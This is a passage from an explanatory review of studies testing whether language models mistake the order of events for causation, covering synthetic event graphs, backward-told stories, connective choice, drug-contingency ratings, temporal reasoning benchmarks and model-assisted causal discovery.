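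The results also have a simpler explanation. A model that has often seen "event5" followed by "event3" may give "event3" a high probability after any phrase that begins with "event5". Because the researchers scored only the last event in each test sentence, this learned word order would look like a causal inference. They also tried sentences with no causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y", and the model still favored the trained order. The tendency to name causes first may strengthen the error, but the experiment does not show that the error depends on it.

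*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that, in more natural text, some models did significantly worse when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link.

### From "before" to "because"

When the researchers mixed "X preceded Y" with "Y followed X", the models could no longer rely on the order of mention and had to use the stated order of events. More often than not, they correctly inferred one thing, that the later event did not cause the earlier one. The 7-billion-parameter model chose "Y does not cause X" over "Y causes X" in 76.9 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50.

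But the models also tended to conclude that the earlier event caused the later one. Models of all three sizes did this more than a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and the larger models did it more often. In a simpler test with only two options, "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest model chose the causal link 71.3 per cent of the time.

Joshi and colleagues call this the post hoc fallacy, although every pair in this test did have a causal link in the hidden graph. The models' conclusion was true, but the sentences they had learned from did not justify it. The recipe for the graph produces roughly 130 direct links among 4,950 pairs of events. Someone who knew only that recipe and the order of two events should therefore put the probability of a direct link at about 3 per cent. (The scenarios did contain another hint, since causally linked events were more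 likely to appear together.)

The models failed to infer causes from counterfactuals, which are better evidence than the order of events. If Y would not have happened without X, and nothing else could have brought Y about, then X causes Y. After training on such counterfactuals, the smallest model inferred the causal link in only 28.7 per cent of cases, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models did no better than guessing either.

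Further fine-tuning reduced the post hoc inferences. The researchers added explicit statements to the scenarios, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", and tested the model on pairs it had seen no such statement about. It now chose "neither causes the other" more often than "X causes Y".

This shows that a model can learn not to treat every earlier event as a cause. But the new answer was false, because these pairs had causal links too. Someone who knew only the order should have answered "I can't tell", which was not an option. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that learned what can be inferred from order from one that learned to say "no link" more often.

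### Stories told backwards

Real stories usually contain more information about causes than a sentence like "event7 preceded event28". Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested models on stories with each causal link stated outright in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They mainly report results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024.

Each story followed a chain of events, such as an art exhibition that led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. Some stories told the chain forwards. Others began with the fundraiser, explained that the wine tasting had made it possible, and mentioned the exhibition last. Researchers who had not seen the chains could work out the correct order from 98 of 100 stories, so the backward versions were understandable.

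GPT-4o did very well on forward stories. It was much less accurate on backward ones, often taking the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Longer chains tended to make this worse. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples did not noticeably help.

Another approach improved the model's results on backward stories. The researchers asked the model to write down each story's whole causal graph, then read the answers off the graph without consulting the model again. This worked as well on backward stories as on forward ones. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model both its own graph and the story and asked the question again.

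Yamin and colleagues conjecture that drawing the graph forces the model to reason about the whole story, and that showing it the story again brings back the shortcut. The method also makes the task easier because each sentence in these stories states one link. The model can copy the links one at a time, then follow a path through the finished graph mechanically. The method would be less useful for a text that reports only when events happened, because the model would have to infer which events to link.

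The same method helped when a story contradicted what the model had learned in training. For example, a chain of real causal claims might lead from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices, which the model considered unlikely. The researchers built stories from sentences on Wikipedia and other web pages, always in forward order, and measured how often the model was right:

| Causal link in the story | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted graph |
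|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model's prior knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Prior knowledge can also override the order of events in a video. *What Happens When* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Gemini model on instructional videos, first in their original order and then with the events shuffled. When a model ordered the events correctly in the original video but incorrectly in the shuffled one, it gave the same order both times in more than 78 per cent of cases, reporting the sensible sequence instead of the one on screen. People make a similar mistake when they see a presumed cause as having come first, but the process behind it may be different.

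### Choosing between "then" and "so"

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reader can tell a mere sequence from a causal link. It uses 600 pairs of sentences, such as "Martina has been vaccinated" and "Martina has less chance of getting the flu", each joined in both orders with "then", "after", "so" and "because". Fifteen native English speakers rated how acceptable each of the 4,800 combinations was, and the best-rated word determined whether the relation counted as temporal or causal.

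The researchers then asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to choose or rate the connecting words. Even the best models struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy. They confused temporal relations with causal ones, and the order of the sentences strongly affected their answers.

In *Seeing Cause and Time*, Ergoli, Bondielli and Lenci turned 388 of these items into pairs of pictures. They gave two models, released in 2024 and 2025, the pictures without the sentences and asked whether each pair showed a causal or a merely temporal relation.

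| Model | Causal pairs labelled correctly | Temporal pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | 86% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 87% |

Llama correctly labelled 86 per cent of causal pairs, but if all its mistakes on temporal pairs were "causal" answers, it also gave that answer for 60 per cent of temporal pairs. It would then have been only 1.4 times as likely to answer "causal" for a causal pair as for a temporal one. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 4.5. Gemini more often made the opposite mistake of treating causal pairs as mere sequences, so models differ in how often they read "before" as "because". Both models had trouble when the pictures showed the events in reverse order.

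Verb forms also affect which earlier event is a plausible cause. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a story in which Rob is in the kitchen, Alisha is arranging flowers in a vase, and there is a sudden loud noise. If Rob "was washing the dishes", he may have dropped one. If he "washed the dishes", he had finished, and the noise more likely came from the vase. Rob's washing comes before the noise in both versions, so a reader has to notice whether it was still going on.

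The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o. When someone in a story "was running" down the stairs, the models correctly accepted 18 per cent of the time that the person was not yet downstairs, compared with 71 per cent for people. The models also struggled to use such verb forms to work out causes. A model that treats an unfinished event as finished may wrongly dismiss it as a possible cause.

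### Useless medicines and broken mirrors

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the task in which people rate a useless drug. The models received 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without treatment, and rated each treatment on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were zero |
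|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge about real drugs cannot explain the ratings as a whole, because the models rated invented treatments at least as highly. Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and for those a model might reasonably have relied on prior knowledge over a short list of patients.

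The design probably made the models look worse than necessary. The scale allowed mistakes in only one direction, which also inflates people's ratings. The prompts that the same group printed in a 2024 paper allowed only a number as a reply. To find the contingency, a model has to count four kinds of patients and compare two rates, and it could not write any of this down. Models that can work through the counts before answering might do much better, and the researchers suggest testing this.

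That earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), also tested models on the temporal priority principle. The same three models read a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and two accounts from believers. In one account, the bad luck had begun before the mirror broke, and in the other, it had a more ordinary explanation. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The average rating was 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

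Carro and colleagues conclude that the models often overlooked the order of events, unlike the models of Joshi and colleagues, which usually rejected backward links. But the models had to estimate P(bad luck | broken mirror). If breaking a mirror is harmless, this should equal the base rate of bad luck, which is above zero because people also have bad luck without breaking mirrors. An average rating of 57 does look high for seven years of bad luck, but the test cannot show how much of any rating is due to the superstition.

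### What newer models do

All these results come from models released by early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the "before" and "because" experiment with 2026 models, so the size of the error in current models is unknown. A related study covers newer models, but it concerns when events happened, not what caused them.

In October 2026, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models 360 stories, each with a list of its events. The models had to work out how every pair of events was related in time. About a quarter of the pairs in which one event came wholly before the other appeared in the story in reverse order. Four models produced enough usable answers to compare:

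| Model | Correct when told in order | Correct when told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% |

The percentages are low partly because the models had to fill in a huge table. The researchers counted a row as missing if it had one symbol too many or too few, and they counted missing answers as wrong. But when DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-6-Luna actually gave wrong answers for reversed pairs, about three quarters of those answers followed the order of the story.

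The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for the correct label and the distance between sentences, but Sakhawat and colleagues explain that this analysis could not have detected the effect. The models labelled each pair in the order of the event list, so "after" was the correct label exactly when the list put the later event first. Holding the correct label fixed therefore also held the order of the list fixed, which hid its influence. A second analysis, which allowed the story and the list to mislead the models jointly, found a significant effect for every model except GPT-6-Luna.

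One misleading order had little effect on the accuracy of the two best models. DeepSeek was right on 91 to 92 per cent of the pairs it answered when at most one of the two orders was misleading. When both were, its accuracy fell to 74 per cent and GPT-6-Luna's to 71 per cent. Gemini did badly whenever the list was out of order, regardless of the story's order. The study did not include the strongest models available at the time and used only one prompt, so these figures may not apply to other models or tasks.

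*CLEAR-3K* (2026) tested how well 21 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, could judge whether one statement explains another. Small models tended to reject too many causal explanations, while larger ones tended to accept too many. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that larger models made more post hoc inferences, but the models in *CLEAR-3K* seemed to be misled by similar wording in the two statements rather than by the order of events.

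When a model reads a long text, it may instead miss causes. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) asked models to reconstruct the causal diagrams in 292 academic papers from the text alone. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.85 out of 1 for the validity of the links it drew, but only 0.31 for finding the links in the papers' diagrams. The task does not test the effect of event order separately, but a model that treated every earlier event as a cause would have drawn far more links.

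*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing tests give an incomplete picture. Many cover only a few models, and many score only the final answer. A correct final answer is particularly uninformative here because causes usually come before their effects, so a model that always picked the earlier event would get most questions about real causal pairs right.

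### Explaining price moves with the morning's news

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (June 2026) uses a language model to explain price changes in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. For each change, the model looks for a cause among recent earlier news that is relevant and would move the price in the observed direction.

One contract concerned a rise in interest rates by the Bank of Japan. Its price jumped from 0.69 to 0.84 just after an article reported that the bank would consider the pros and cons of an increase. The model identified the article as the cause, which is plausible. Another contract would pay out if the cryptocurrency Ethereum reached $6,000. The contract's price fell from 0.32 to 0.23 and then recovered, and the model attributed this to an article that said Ethereum was trading flat. It often attributed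 movements in other Ethereum contracts to the same article, whether their prices had risen or fallen.

An article does not explain a price change if it could just as easily be used to explain the opposite change. Checking that the article came first could not expose this mistake, because in a busy market there is always some earlier article on the right subject. Comparing the price change with what happened after similar articles would have been more useful.

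Order is more helpful when the causal link is already known. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) considers two series of events, such as alerts from two parts of a computer system, when engineers know that one affects the other but not which. The method uses a language model to calculate how probable the combined sequence is under each causal direction, then picks the direction that makes it more probable. On real monitoring data it did significantly better than Granger causality, even though the Granger test used the full numerical series. The method only has to choose a direction, so it avoids the post hoc question of whether there is a link.

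### Treating a model's suggestion as an assumption

Researchers have begun to use language models to assist causal discovery programs like those in the children's health study. A model can read the names of the variables and suggest which belong to an earlier stage, and the program then rules out arrows from later stages to earlier ones. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) accept such suggestions as assumptions for the user to review, but not as causal evidence. They warn against software that turns hints about time into fixed stages without telling the user.

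Their reason is that nobody can tell from the finished graph where an arrow came from. It may come from the data, a common belief in the model's training text, the wording of the prompt, or a mechanism the model made up. In their system, the model can explain methods and point out problems in the data, while established algorithms draw the graph. The user must explicitly approve any restriction on the arrows.

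Human experts also rely on what they have read, and their suggestions about order can be wrong too, so these are worth checking as well. Unlike most causal claims, a claim about order is often easy to check, because someone can look up when each measurement was taken and when each condition began.

A user's approval does little good without such a check. In the earlier example of the undiagnosed muscle disease, a model might well suggest putting inactivity before the diagnosis. This sounds sensible and matches the dates in the records, but a user who approved it would rule out the true arrow.
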